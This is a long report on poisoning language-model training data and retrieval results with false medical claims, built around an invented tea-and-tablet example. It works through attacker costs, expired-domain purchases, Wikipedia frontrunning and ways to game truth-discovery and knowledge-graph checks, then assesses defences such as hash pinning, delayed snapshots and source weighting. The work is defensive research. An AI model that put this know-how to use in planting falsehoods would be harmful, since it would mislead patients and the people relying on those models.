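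The legal risk depends on the country and the claim. The tablet's manufacturer might sue over a false statement that its product damages the liver. Prosecutors could investigate if the attacker had bet on the company's share price, stolen a researcher's identity or broken into someone's website. There seems to be no established case about a claim planted in training data, so this risk can't be priced reliably. It is probably lower for an anonymous attacker abroad than for a competing company with assets to lose.

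### Planting text for retrieval instead

An attacker who only wants chatbots to repeat a falsehood could instead publish a web article, which is much cheaper. Thomas Germain's hot-dog article took him 20 minutes. Even with a new domain and an hour of paid work, a similar attempt would cost well under $100.

| | Retrieval | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| False pages needed | Sometimes one | Probably hundreds or more |
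| Time until the effect appears | A day or so in Germain's test | Six months to a year or more |
| Feedback for the attacker | Immediate | Once per new model |
| How long the effect lasts | While the search tool finds and trusts the page | Possibly for as long as people use the model |
| Visible to the user | Often, through a link to the source | Usually not |

The attacker can also correct a failed attempt the same afternoon. Success still isn't certain, because a false page about a well-documented drug would have to compete in search results with pages from manufacturers, regulators and hospitals.

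An attacker willing to wait might find planting a claim in pretraining worth the extra cost, because the claim can appear even when the chatbot doesn't search or when someone runs an open model offline. The answer also usually comes without a link, so a patient who reads that the tea is dangerous has no suspicious website to examine.

An attacker can use both methods at once, because a page written for search tools can also enter the next crawl. They could start with retrieval and treat any effect on training as a bonus. Retrieval is cheap and gives quick results, so few people have a reason to pay for the slower method, which may partly explain why the known cases of false claims in chatbots' answers look like retrieval.

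### Why $60, $5 and 250 documents don't add up to a price

News reports and papers often cite three figures as evidence that poisoning is cheap. The experiments behind them were sound, but each covered a different part of a different attack.

| Figure | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $60 a year | Control of at least 0.01% of the entries in lists of links, mostly to images, through expired domains | Writing false text, and getting it into a corpus made from snapshots |
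| $5 | Writing 2,000 false vaccine articles | Placing them online and getting them past filters, because the researchers added them directly |
| 250 documents | Teaching a model to produce gibberish after a trigger | Placing the documents, and any false factual claim |

Nobody could buy a planted claim for $65, the sum of the dollar figures. The 250 is a number of documents, and those were mostly random text, which costs almost nothing to produce but would probably fail many quality filters.

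Graf and colleagues combine two of the results by dividing the 250 documents by the probability that a comment ends up in the training data. They conclude that an attacker would have to target between 100,000 and 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting. The calculation gives a rough idea of the scale, but no experiment has shown that a model would learn anything from 250 short comments.

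## Hash pinning and delayed snapshots

Dataset makers can use two defences, neither of which checks whether a text is true. Hash pinning blocks attackers who buy an expired domain and rely on downloaders accepting whatever its addresses now serve. Dataset makers can also change how they take snapshots, which hinders attackers who must time their Wikipedia edits to land just before the pages are copied.

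### How a hash check works

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short code that serves as the file's fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 produces a code of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given SHA-256 code.

Carlini and colleagues proposed the following check for datasets released as lists of links:

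1. The maintainer collects an item x, computes its hash H(x) and publishes the hash next to the item's address.
2. A later downloader fetches whatever the address now serves, x′, and computes H(x′).
3. The downloader keeps the item if H(x′) = H(x) and discards it otherwise.

The hash check rejects any item changed after the maintainer computed its hash, no matter who owns the domain. A new owner of the domain can make an item disappear from later downloads but can't replace it.

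A hash check can't detect text that was already false when the maintainer collected it. If a maintainer had listed the second bixonimania preprint in 2024, the fabricated paper would have passed every check while the file stayed the same. If the server had later replaced the paper with a withdrawal notice, the check would have rejected the notice, because a correction changes the hash just as an attack does.

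A hash also protects an item only against changes made after the hash is computed. Carlini's team had no original image files for LAION-400M, so the hashes that now accompany that dataset may come from a later download. If an attacker had replaced an image before then, the hash would match the replacement.

### The cost in lost data

The hashes take up little space. The 5.8 billion images in LAION-5B came to 240 terabytes, according to the PyPI documentation for *img2dataset*, a program that downloads the images on such lists. Their SHA-256 hashes, at 32 bytes each, would add less than 0.1% to that.

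The main drawback of the hash check is that it discards usable images. Websites often resize, crop or recompress their pictures, and any of these changes the hash. Carlini's team compared the original CC-3M images from 2018 with a new download in 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched. Anyone who enforced the check would have lost the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still available.

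Nearly all of those 1.8 million changes were probably harmless, because the team's search for real attacks on CC-3M found only a squatter's advertisements. An attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of at least 0.08% of the dataset, or about 2,600 images. A developer would have to discard all 1.8 million changed images to block an attack of that size, nearly 700 for each image the attacker could replace.

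Text pages would probably fail even more often, because many contain a date, a visitor count or a list of related articles that changes from day to day. Hashing only the extracted article would help, but the maintainer and the downloader would have to use the same extraction software.

A perceptual hash summarises how an image looks, so a resized copy gets the same code or a very similar one. COYO-700M came with hashes of this kind. Carlini and colleagues concluded that switching to them would not meaningfully prevent the attack, because an attacker can adjust a harmful image until its perceptual hash matches the original's. With text, a fingerprint that tolerates small edits would probably still match after someone changed "is safe with this tea" to "is not safe with this tea", without any further adjustment.

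### Who uses hashes

After Carlini's team contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets added SHA-256 hashes of their images: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three LAION datasets from 2022. The 2022 datasets had previously included hashes of only each image's address and caption, which stay the same when someone replaces the image. The three datasets from 2023 still came without image hashes.

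The team also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests to their domains. By default, the program computes a SHA-256 hash of each image it downloads but does not compare it with the published hash. The documentation on PyPI recommends the comparison to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that it also rejects some good images. Nobody seems to have measured how many people turn the option on, so it is unclear how much protection the six datasets' hashes provide in practice.

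Text corpora mostly come as complete files, which are easier to check. In the online discussion *File checksums*, jwkirchenbauer asked for a way to verify downloads of one large corpus. A staff member at Hugging Face, which hosts the corpus, replied that the site already names each stored file after its SHA-256 hash. Wikimedia's new exports also include a list of hashes, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). The engineer responsible chose SHA-256 over the older functions MD5 and SHA-1 because it remains unbroken.

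These hashes show that a file arrived complete and unaltered. They do not protect against frontrunning, because any false sentence in the article when Wikimedia exported it is part of the hashed file.

### Official guidance and signed datasets

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also advises dataset makers to attach a hash to every item and downloaders to discard whatever doesn't match. It recommends that makers download the items on their lists again from time to time and remove or flag any that have changed. Makers could recover some of the lost data by approving harmless changes and publishing new hashes, but for CC-3M that would mean inspecting 1.8 million images.

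The agencies also recommend digital signatures. A dataset maker signs the data with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. The basic check works only if the published list of hashes is genuine. Someone who broke into the maker's server could alter both the items and their hashes, but couldn't produce a valid signature without the secret key.

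The agencies also recommend content credentials, which are signed records attached to a file that describe its origin and any later edits. They caution that these records alone don't show whether the content is true. The attacker in the tea example could sign the false article under their own name, and the credentials would be accurate.

Web crawls, which supply most pretraining text, are harder to protect. The agencies acknowledge that a crawl has no original, vetted version to hash and no trusted curator to notice malicious changes. They advise organisations that can't check such data properly not to use it until some form of trust infrastructure exists. A hospital training a small model on its own records could follow that advice, but a developer that gets three quarters of its corpus from web pages could not.

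### Copying Wikipedia in random order

Carlini's team proposed two defences against frontrunning on Wikipedia. The first is to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker who knows when the snapshot starts still can't tell when the software will reach a particular article. If editors take an average time Δ to remove a bad edit, and the whole snapshot takes a time T, then

share of articles protected ≈ 1 − Δ/T

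The team estimated that a bad edit to English Wikipedia stays online for 2.5 hours (Δ). Over a 24-hour snapshot, such an edit has about a one in ten chance of being online when the software copies the page, so the snapshot misses about 90% of bad edits (1 − 2.5/24).

It is fairer to compare that remaining 10% with the 32% of reverted edits that last more than an hour, since an attacker can time an edit to within about an hour of the copy. By that comparison, random order cuts the attacker's chances by about two thirds. The team estimated a success rate of only 6.5% for a carefully timed edit, but that estimate is deliberately low and counts many uncertain cases as failures, so it doesn't show that random order is useless.

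The formula assumes that the attacker doesn't use other accounts to put the sentence back after an editor removes it. The defense also offers no protection when Δ is longer than T. If editors take a month to notice the false sentence about the tea, the snapshot will include it whatever order the articles are saved in.

### Holding a snapshot for review

The second defence is to copy the articles, wait, and apply any corrections trusted editors make in the meantime before releasing the snapshot. The editors have to be trusted because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete accurate text.

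Based on the team's reversion times, extending the review period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of reverted edits caught in time from 50% to 90%.

Wikimedia doesn't appear to have adopted either defence. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads*, the page where developers find the snapshots, mentions no review period. Developers could create a delay themselves by comparing two consecutive monthly snapshots and keeping only the passages that appear in both. If an attacker had an independent 6.5% chance of getting an edit into each snapshot, the chance of getting it into both would be about 0.4%. The corpus would lack up to a month of genuine updates, which is a small loss for a model that takes months to build.

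### Plausible errors outlast the delay

The 90% figure leaves out edits that nobody noticed, so a small 2008 experiment is a better guide to how long plausible falsehoods last. Magnus inserted minor errors into Wikipedia's biographies of philosophers, and editors corrected only a third to a half of them within 48 hours (The Scholarly Kitchen, *48 hours on wikipedia*, 2008). Magnus later repeated the test and found "surprisingly similar results" (*Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, 2023).

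At those rates, half to two thirds of the errors would have passed a two-day review. The median response time in the first test was two and a quarter hours, which suggests that editors who notice an error usually do so quickly and that a slightly longer wait would catch few more errors.

Editors had marked some of the uncorrected errors as needing a citation. Wikimedia Enterprise now supplies a count of these marks for each article, so a developer could leave out marked articles, though this would also remove a great deal of accurate text.

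Much longer delays would catch more, as xcollazo's count of reverted edits shows, although its figures for all Wikimedia sites are lower than those for English Wikipedia alone.

| Length of review | Share of eventually reverted edits caught |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 55% |
| 7 days | 62% |
| 30 days | 70% |
| 90 days | 77% |
| 1 year | 87% |

Scientific errors can last longer still. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,181 citations of retracted papers on English Wikipedia. About 72% needed correction, because editors had added them either before the retraction or afterwards without a warning. These citations remained uncorrected for a median of 3.7 years. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* gives medians of 228 days in the physical sciences, 1,846 days in the health sciences and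 2,720 days in the life sciences.

Nobody is known to have added these citations to deceive a model, and a retracted paper may have looked sound when an editor first cited it. A fabricated paper that no journal had retracted could look just as sound when cited for a false sentence about the tea. An editor would have to read the paper critically to catch it, and a day's delay makes that only slightly more likely.

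Alerts may help more than waiting. RetractionBot checks Wikipedia's references against a database of retractions, and editors tended to correct a citation sooner when the bot had flagged it. But the bot can't flag a fabricated paper that nobody has retracted.

### Public logs of dataset contents

Carlini's team also proposed public logs of what datasets contain, modelled on certificate transparency. Websites use certificates to prove their identity to browsers, and certificate transparency records those certificates in public logs that anyone can inspect. Nobody can delete or alter an entry without leaving evidence, so a site's owner can discover a certificate that someone obtained for it without permission.

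A similar log for a dataset would record every address, caption and hash. The maintainer could not secretly give one user a different list from everyone else, and outsiders could search the log for wrong captions and expired domains.

Developers who don't want to reveal their data could publish a single hash that represents all of it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains how to do this with a Merkle tree. Software hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any document changes the root. To prove that a document is in a collection of n, the developer needs to supply only about log₂ n other hashes. For the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's final mix, that is 32 hashes, or about one kilobyte.

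Several recent projects build on this idea. *Poisoned Acoustics*, a 2026 study of attacks on audio data, proposes publishing the root in a permanent log and stopping training if the data doesn't match it. *Atlas* (2025) links the records of successive stages so an auditor can trace a finished model back to its datasets. The training framework OpenFL already includes tools for checking a dataset against a root hash, described in its *Verifiable Datasets and Data Sources*.

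When a poisoning attack happens, most organisations lack the records to establish what data they trained the model on, according to *Datasig* (2025), in which the security company Trail of Bits introduces its own fingerprinting tool.

A log could help after someone discovers the false claim, though it would not keep the article about the tea out of a corpus. An investigator with a copy of the article could ask a developer to prove that a particular corpus contained it. The proof would work only for an exact copy of the text as the developer stored it, so if an attacker had published 2,000 differently worded articles, investigators would have to check each one separately. A basic Merkle tree also can't prove that a document is absent. Investigators would learn more from an open corpus like Olmo 3's, where they can search for the claim itself.

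## Giving more weight to trusted sources

Hash checks and delayed snapshots treat a medical journal and an anonymous website alike. A developer can also favour sources with a good reputation, as a careful reader would. Source weighting takes four main forms:

- blocking domains, so that nothing from them enters the corpus
- scoring pages with a quality classifier and dropping those with low scores
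- repeating some sources in the training mix and using only part of others
- labelling documents with their origin during training, so that the model can learn to treat sources differently

### What a current pipeline favours

Olmo 3 combines blocking, scoring and repetition. Its blocklist covers spam and adult sites, so it wouldn't stop a serious-sounding article about the tea. Software then divides the remaining web pages into 480 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 20 quality levels, and gives the higher-scoring groups more weight. In the developers' illustration, it drops the lowest-scoring 40% of pages on a topic and includes the top 5% seven times.

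The amount of text used from each source, divided by the amount available, gives that source's average weight.

| Source | Available (billion tokens) | Used (billion tokens) | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 | 152 | 4.5 |
| Code | 137 | 409 | 3.0 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 | 50.8 | 2.4 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 0.8 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
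| Other web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 0.6 |

The developers chose this mix of sources for its predicted benchmark scores, and the weights don't follow the sources' reputations. Wikipedia gets barely more weight than ordinary web pages, while mathematical pages appear more than four times on average.

The shorter training stage that follows is weighted similarly. About 5.9 billion of its 100 billion tokens are multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from Reddit discussions of academic subjects, while reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages make up only 3 billion. Both sets raised benchmark scores, but a benchmark average is weak evidence of how accurate a source is on drug interactions.

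### Repetition also multiplies planted text

Suppose that a developer repeats a trusted source five times and uses everything else once. The corpus contains 90 documents that falsely link the tea and the tablet to liver damage and 10 that correctly describe the combination as safe. The idealised model from earlier, which reproduces the frequencies in its training text, would then repeat the false version at these rates:

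| Documents in the trusted source | False exposures | True exposures | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Only the true ones | 90 | 50 | 64% |
| Both true and false | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| Only the false ones | 450 | 10 | 98% |

Giving a trusted source more weight helps when the source contains the truth and not the falsehood. The attacker would then need 450 false documents to get back to 90%. But if the attacker can plant documents in the trusted source, 18 there provide as many exposures as 90 elsewhere. For an uncontested claim, the trusted source has no true documents to repeat, so giving it more weight does not counter the false ones.

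Repeating a document may be nearly as effective as writing new ones. Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of fine-tuning constant while reducing the number of different documents, so each one appeared more often. A much smaller set worked about as well for plausible falsehoods, but for one of the least plausible claims, cutting the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000 lowered the rate of false answers from 80% to 50%.

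The attacker's cost for each time the model sees the claim is

cost per exposure = c / (p × r)

where c is the cost of writing and placing a document, p is its inclusion probability and r is the number of times the developer repeats it. With five repeats, getting a document into the trusted source has to cost more than five times as much as getting one in through the open web. Otherwise, the weighting makes the attack cheaper.

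Journals easily pass this test. By the earlier estimates, an attacker pays about $1.60 in domain fees for each of their own articles that reaches the corpus, while a paper mill might charge $3,000 for a paper. But posting a preprint can be free. If the developer gives all academic PDFs the same extra weight, the attacker will post a preprint instead of buying a journal article.

### Quality scores reflect style and topic

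The tests of planted comments and restyled pages suggested that quality classifiers score a page on its style and topic, not its truth, so a fluent fabricated paper may score well.

A classifier trained on examples of true and false text can fail in the same way. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examines a widely used collection of real and fake news on which classifiers get nearly perfect scores. One metadata field alone separates the real articles from the fake ones exactly. Removing that field and two other giveaways lowered the score by only 1.21 percentage points, because the articles still differed in their editorial conventions.

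The classifiers needed only a few hundred examples to learn these differences. Their performance held up on articles from another period but fell when the sources and topics changed. The paper found no evidence that they relied on whether the content was true. It treats this as a flaw in the benchmark and leaves open whether a better classifier could tell true content from false. A pretraining filter built on such data would probably learn to recognize fake news sites, which a fabricated paper in a standard journal format does not resemble.

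Developers could rate whole sites instead of pages, but automatic ratings are weakest at identifying unreliable sites, which is what a defender most needs them to do. *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024) estimates the reliability of news sites from the connections among 17,000 of them. On a scale of 0 to 100, its best method scored 90 at identifying reliable sites and 55 at identifying unreliable ones. Its overall accuracy was 84%, but calling every site reliable would have been about 75% accurate, because about a quarter of the sites were unreliable.

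Human ratings have problems too. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026), which studies how fact-checking models respond to reliability labels, argues that the labels reflect contestable judgements and shouldn't decide a verdict. It also notes that an attacker might gain control of the labels.

### Does a famous institution make a falsehood easier to learn?

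Even if false text gets past the filters, a model might learn less from it when it comes from a doubtful source. Slocum's team tested this by having a language model rewrite their synthetic documents in three ways. One version attributed the false claims to well-known, credible people and institutions, another attributed them to believable invented ones, and the third removed all names and affiliations. Models trained on each version learned the false facts about equally well.

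Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered the models' belief on some tests. The reason is unclear, because this rewriting also made the documents more generic. The drop was largest on a test that confronted the model with highly technical text, which may have favoured models trained on technical documents.

In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues started with draft documents that contradicted the invented story, mentioned the false fact only vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders for names. Removing the contradictions or stating the fact more directly made the models believe it substantially more. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

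This suggests that forging a famous hospital's name on the tea article would do little to change what a model learns. A respected name could still help the article attract links or get past an editor. In the experiment, the fine-tuning documents about a false fact all supported it, so the results don't show what models learn when a respected source and a doubtful one disagree, as they would about a contested claim in pretraining.

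### Learning which source is usually right

Other experiments do make sources disagree and give the model evidence about which one is right. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, used two random strings to represent a reliable and an unreliable source. Both sources defined made-up aliases for famous people, for example stating that "xyz" means Cleopatra.

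The experiment had two stages:

1. The model trained on definitions from both sources, along with questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always agreed with the reliable source's definitions and contradicted the other source's.
2. The model trained on new definitions from both sources, without any questions or answers. All the new definitions were true, so only the source label distinguished them.

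The model then answered questions about the new aliases better when the reliable source had defined them, a small but statistically significant difference. It had learned in the first stage which source to give more weight.

This ability could also help an attacker. When the reliable source was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed that source's occasional false definitions more than the unreliable source's occasional true ones. If models learn about websites in the same way, they would absorb a false article more if it appeared in a generally accurate journal.

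An unfamiliar source may not be at a disadvantage either. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with definitions from a source it had never seen than with those from the reliable source. The researchers couldn't explain this result, and it reversed when they combined the two stages of training.

*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a larger effect in GPT-3 (175 billion parameters). Two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. For 40 of these, the training text also included examples showing which outlet was right. The researchers then asked the model to describe the other 20.

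| How often TechNews was right in training | How often the model sided with TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model only had to recall a description. Early attempts to test whether it would also act on the more reliable one were inconclusive.

It is unclear whether either result would carry over to pretraining. Krasheninnikov and colleagues first noticed the effect at 1 billion parameters and found that it grew in larger models, which is encouraging. But the effect weakened with larger batches, where the model learns from more examples at once, and effectively disappeared when each batch contained the whole dataset. The larger Olmo 3 model uses batches of 8 million tokens, which is a lot of text but a tiny fraction of its corpus, and the experiments don't show whether the effect depends on a batch's absolute size or its share of the dataset.

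The biggest difference is how much other text confirms or contradicts a source's claims. The training data had enough of this text to give each invented source a clear record, but the web would have little that confirms or contradicts what an obscure site publishes about a tea.

### Labelling pages with their web address

A model can't easily learn how reliable a website has been if its training text doesn't show where each page came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before every document for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it.

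Labelling improved average benchmark scores at every model size tested, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with labels on 160 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 240 billion.

When the researchers replaced each domain name with a random string, the average benchmark score was just as high, so the better scores don't show that the model learned to trust accurate sources. The labels seem to help by showing which documents belong together. The model may use those groups to learn more from useful sources, but the researchers also suggest that it may just organise the text better without judging its quality.

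One of the ten benchmarks, TruthfulQA, tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. Labelling raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5, but training an unlabelled model on more text or on better-selected text raised it to 37.8. Each method had only one training run, so this is weak evidence that labels protect against falsehoods. The study didn't test planted claims or the effect of post-training.

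Labels can also influence a trained model's answers. Putting the address of a trivia site before commonsense questions raised accuracy from 54.7% to 60.9%, while the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board, lowered it to 53.6%. Even invented addresses worked if they suggested the right kind of content. A developer could therefore put a trusted address before every medical question, although this might not help if the trusted sources contain nothing about the tea.

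An attacker could register a domain that sounds like a medical authority, or buy a medical society's expired domain. Labeling sources with random strings instead of domain names would hide a respectable-sounding name, apparently without hurting performance. But the buyer of an expired domain would still benefit from the previous owner's record, because the label stays the same when ownership changes.

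Two other studies suggest limits to labelling. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that adding web addresses sped up training but that adding quality scores or topics made no noticeable difference, but Gao and colleagues got almost the same benefit from detailed topic labels as from domain names. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in experiments with artificial grammars that labels made models worse at interpreting short prompts and better at tasks with longer ones. This could be a problem for patients, who often ask short questions, but it is unclear whether the result applies to ordinary language.

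### Filtering comments and retracted papers

Weighting by website works badly for comments, because a respected site can publish a careful article and a stranger's false claim on the same page. Graf and colleagues suggest three changes to the data pipeline, none of which they tested:

- separating comments from the main text, then removing them or filtering them by their own quality and age
- flagging or giving less weight to pages where people can post without an account
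- comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier

Separating comments from the article is probably the best of these options, because it doesn't affect the article's weight. Giving the whole page less weight would penalise a writer for having an open comment form. Comparing crawls could reveal a sudden increase in similar comments, but many new comments are honest. Website owners can also help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and moderating repetitive comments.

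Retraction lists allow more precise filtering because they name individual papers. A developer can check a corpus against the list and delete every match, but journals often retract papers too late. The second bixonimania preprint and the Cureus paper that mentioned the disease had not yet been retracted when Olmo 3 came out, so even a check on the day of release would have missed them.

Deleting a retracted paper doesn't remove news stories, blog posts or other papers that repeat its findings. Matching papers to retraction notices can also fail if the text has lost the paper's identifier. The Olmo developers, for example, strip web addresses from their PDFs, so they would need to look for retractions first.

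Filtering out retracted papers is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and can keep a paper known to be false out of later corpora. Deleting the paper is probably better than adding a warning to it, since warnings hardly reduced belief in plausible falsehoods in Slocum's experiments.

### The cost to honest authors

A strict preference for established sources also excludes honest people with no reputation. Suppose that one in 100,000 articles from unfamiliar sites is planted, and that a developer rejects half of those articles without knowing which are planted. The developer would lose about 100,000 honest articles for every planted one removed. Rejecting more articles would remove more planted ones, but the ratio would stay the same.

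Most websites are too small for a model or a rating system to learn much about them. In the corpus that Gao's team used for their main experiments, the largest 2% of domains, each with more than about 100 documents, supplied 65% of the text. An independent researcher's site would usually be among the other 98%.

Quality classifiers may also favour writing by people with more resources. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tests a copy of GPT-3's quality filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. It assumes that schools in wealthier areas will produce writing closer to the formal, professional prose that such filters reward. A small journal whose authors write in a second language could face the same disadvantage, even if its research is sound.

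Excluding small sources can even help an attacker. If the only accurate page about the tea is on a local pharmacist's blog, removing it leaves the false claim unchallenged. Graf's team warns that in languages with little text online, an attacker could more easily make planted text a large share of what is available. A strict list of trusted sources would make that harder, but it might leave too little text to train a useful model.

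Developers could limit these losses by applying strict rules only to subjects where errors are dangerous, such as drug safety. This would be feasible because Olmo's pipeline already sorts pages by topic. A small journal would still be at a disadvantage if it were the first to report a real drug interaction.

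## Checking claims against other sources

A developer can judge a claim by how many other sources agree with it, rather than by who published it. The simplest consensus check keeps a claim only if at least k independent sources state it. Carlini and colleagues propose this for general web crawls. In their example, a developer trusts an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so an attacker has to poison many sites instead of one. They leave the details to future work because a workable rule depends on how each developer processes the data.

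### Requiring five sources

Suppose that a developer sets k at 5 and counts each website as one source.

| Who states the claim | Sources | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker with one website warns that the tea and the tablet damage the liver | 1 | Rejected |
| The same attacker repeats the warning on five websites | 5 | Accepted |
| Researchers report a real drug interaction in a single paper | 1 | Rejected |

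The attacker's five domains would cost about $75 a year. Setting k at 100 would raise that to $1,500 but also remove every true finding that fewer than 100 sites have reported.

Checking a claim against other sources fails here because an attacker can make sources that repeat the same claim look independent. Agreement is strong evidence only if the sources reached their conclusions separately. If five sources each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If four of them copied the fifth, that chance is 20%.

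Counting the websites that repeat a claim doesn't show whether they copied it from one another or from a single source. Graf and colleagues' work on comments suggests that an attacker could place the same claim on five unrelated people's sites without buying a domain. Honest authors also copy false claims, as the Cureus authors did when they repeated the bixonimania hoax.

The rule also can't distinguish new claims that are true from new claims that are false. When researchers first report a real drug interaction, the claim has one source and nothing contradicts it, just like a claim about an invented interaction.

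### Estimating reliability and truth together

Truth discovery methods give some sources more weight than others without anyone rating the sources in advance. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) explain in *A Survey on Truth Discovery* that these methods treat a source as reliable if its claims are often true, and a claim as probably true if reliable sources state it. The software starts by guessing either which sources are reliable or which claims are true, uses that guess to estimate the other, and repeats.

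Giving more weight to sources with better records can overrule a majority. In the survey's example, three sources list the birthplaces of six politicians, and two of the sources give Barack Obama's as Kenya. The third gives Hawaii, and its answer wins because it has the best record of the three, agreeing with at least one other source on four of the other five politicians.

Google researchers applied the idea to the web. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, extracted 2.8 billion facts from web pages, each in the form of a subject, a relation and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The basic calculation has four steps:

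1. Give every source the same starting accuracy, such as 0.8.
2. For each fact, calculate how probable each competing value is, given the accuracy of the sources that state it.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the values it states.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The full system also separates false statements on a page from mistakes by the extraction software, which are far more common.

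For a yes-or-no claim, a source with accuracy A multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by A/(1 − A), which is 4 when A is 0.8. Suppose three pharmacology sites describe the tea as safe to take with the tablet, and each also states 19 facts that many other sites confirm. The attacker's sites state only the false claim.

| | Two attacker sites | Five attacker sites |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the false claim after one round | 20% | 94% |
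| New accuracy of the attacker's sites | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| New accuracy of the pharmacology sites | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Probability of the false claim after two rounds | Almost zero | 99% |

Repetition therefore strengthens whichever side is ahead after the first round. If colluding sites outnumber honest ones, the method accepts their claim and then raises their accuracy scores for it. The attacker can also protect a losing site's score by adding true facts copied from elsewhere. With 19 such facts, each site in the first column would keep an accuracy of 0.96.

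Li and colleagues point out that most of these methods accept a value that no source disputes, so an uncontested claim is even easier for the attacker.

Some cross-checking software tries to detect copying by looking for shared mistakes, since independent sources seldom make the same ones. But the software first has to recognise the mistakes, and sites that share one false claim among many true facts provide little evidence of copying. In 2015, Dong and colleagues described copy detection across billions of web sources as an open problem.

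Their system did work well on established facts. They checked by hand 100 websites that it scored above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's link-based measure of a page's prominence. A method like this could help the obscure but careful sites that source weighting tends to penalise.

The larger test provides little evidence about new claims, however. The researchers checked the extracted facts against Freebase, a public database, and set aside any that it had no entry for, which left only 26%. Results improved considerably when they used known facts to set each source's starting accuracy, instead of starting every source at 0.8. That gain may be overstated, because Freebase supplied both the known facts and the correct answers for the test.

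### Comparing answers with a medical knowledge graph

A defender can also compare each claim with a curated body of knowledge instead of taking a vote. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes such a defence, built by the researchers who planted false vaccine articles in *The Pile*. It checks a model's answers, not its training text, against a knowledge graph, which is a database of concepts and the relations between them.

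The screen works as follows:

1. GPT-4 breaks an answer into relations, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache".
2. A smaller model finds the closest matching concepts and relations in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma".
3. The software accepts a relation if the graph contains it and otherwise treats it as false.

The graph has 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relations. The table shows how well the screen identified harmful text. Recall is the share of harmful items it flagged, precision is the share of flagged items that were harmful, and F1 combines the two.

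| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole passages | 91.9% | 80.3% | 85.7% |
| Single relations | 81.3% | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The screen's recall of 91.9% is high, but its precision depends on how much of the test text was harmful. The researchers also report that the screen classified 78.1% of passages correctly. If all these figures describe the same passages, about 71% of the passages were harmful, and the screen wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. In a million passages of which 1,000 were harmful, it would catch 919 and also flag about 560,000 harmless ones. That error rate is too high for deleting training text, though the screen might be good enough to send a chatbot's riskier answers for a second check.

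Many of the false alarms probably come from gaps in the graph. The screen treats a correct finding as false if the graph lacks it, so it would reject a newly discovered drug interaction until someone updated the graph. Precision fell to 72.1% when the team tried another graph, based on a large collection of medical vocabularies, that contained only about 11% of true relationships.

Negative statements cause the opposite error. The software accepts "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" because the graph doesn't list aspirin as a treatment for it. It would therefore also accept a false claim that two drugs don't interact if the graph lacked that interaction.

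An attacker might also be able to alter the graph, which other researchers had compiled automatically from medical papers. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues tested this on a different graph, which they built from 3.8 million papers. They swapped the names of drugs and diseases that the graph didn't connect into real abstracts. For at least 30% of the drug-disease pairs, one altered abstract was enough to make the extraction software link the two.

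They then had language models write new abstracts and measured how highly the graph ranked a promoted drug's relevance to a disease. A single abstract moved 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 into the top ten. New and rare drugs were easier to promote. A strict filter for suspicious links weakened the attack considerably, but 78.2% of the malicious papers got past a reviewer based on GPT-4.

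The vaccine team also gave its poisoned model a relevant PubMed abstract before each answer and found no significant drop in harmful statements. That model had not been trained to follow instructions or use supplied documents, so a modern assistant might benefit more.

### Fact-checking the training text

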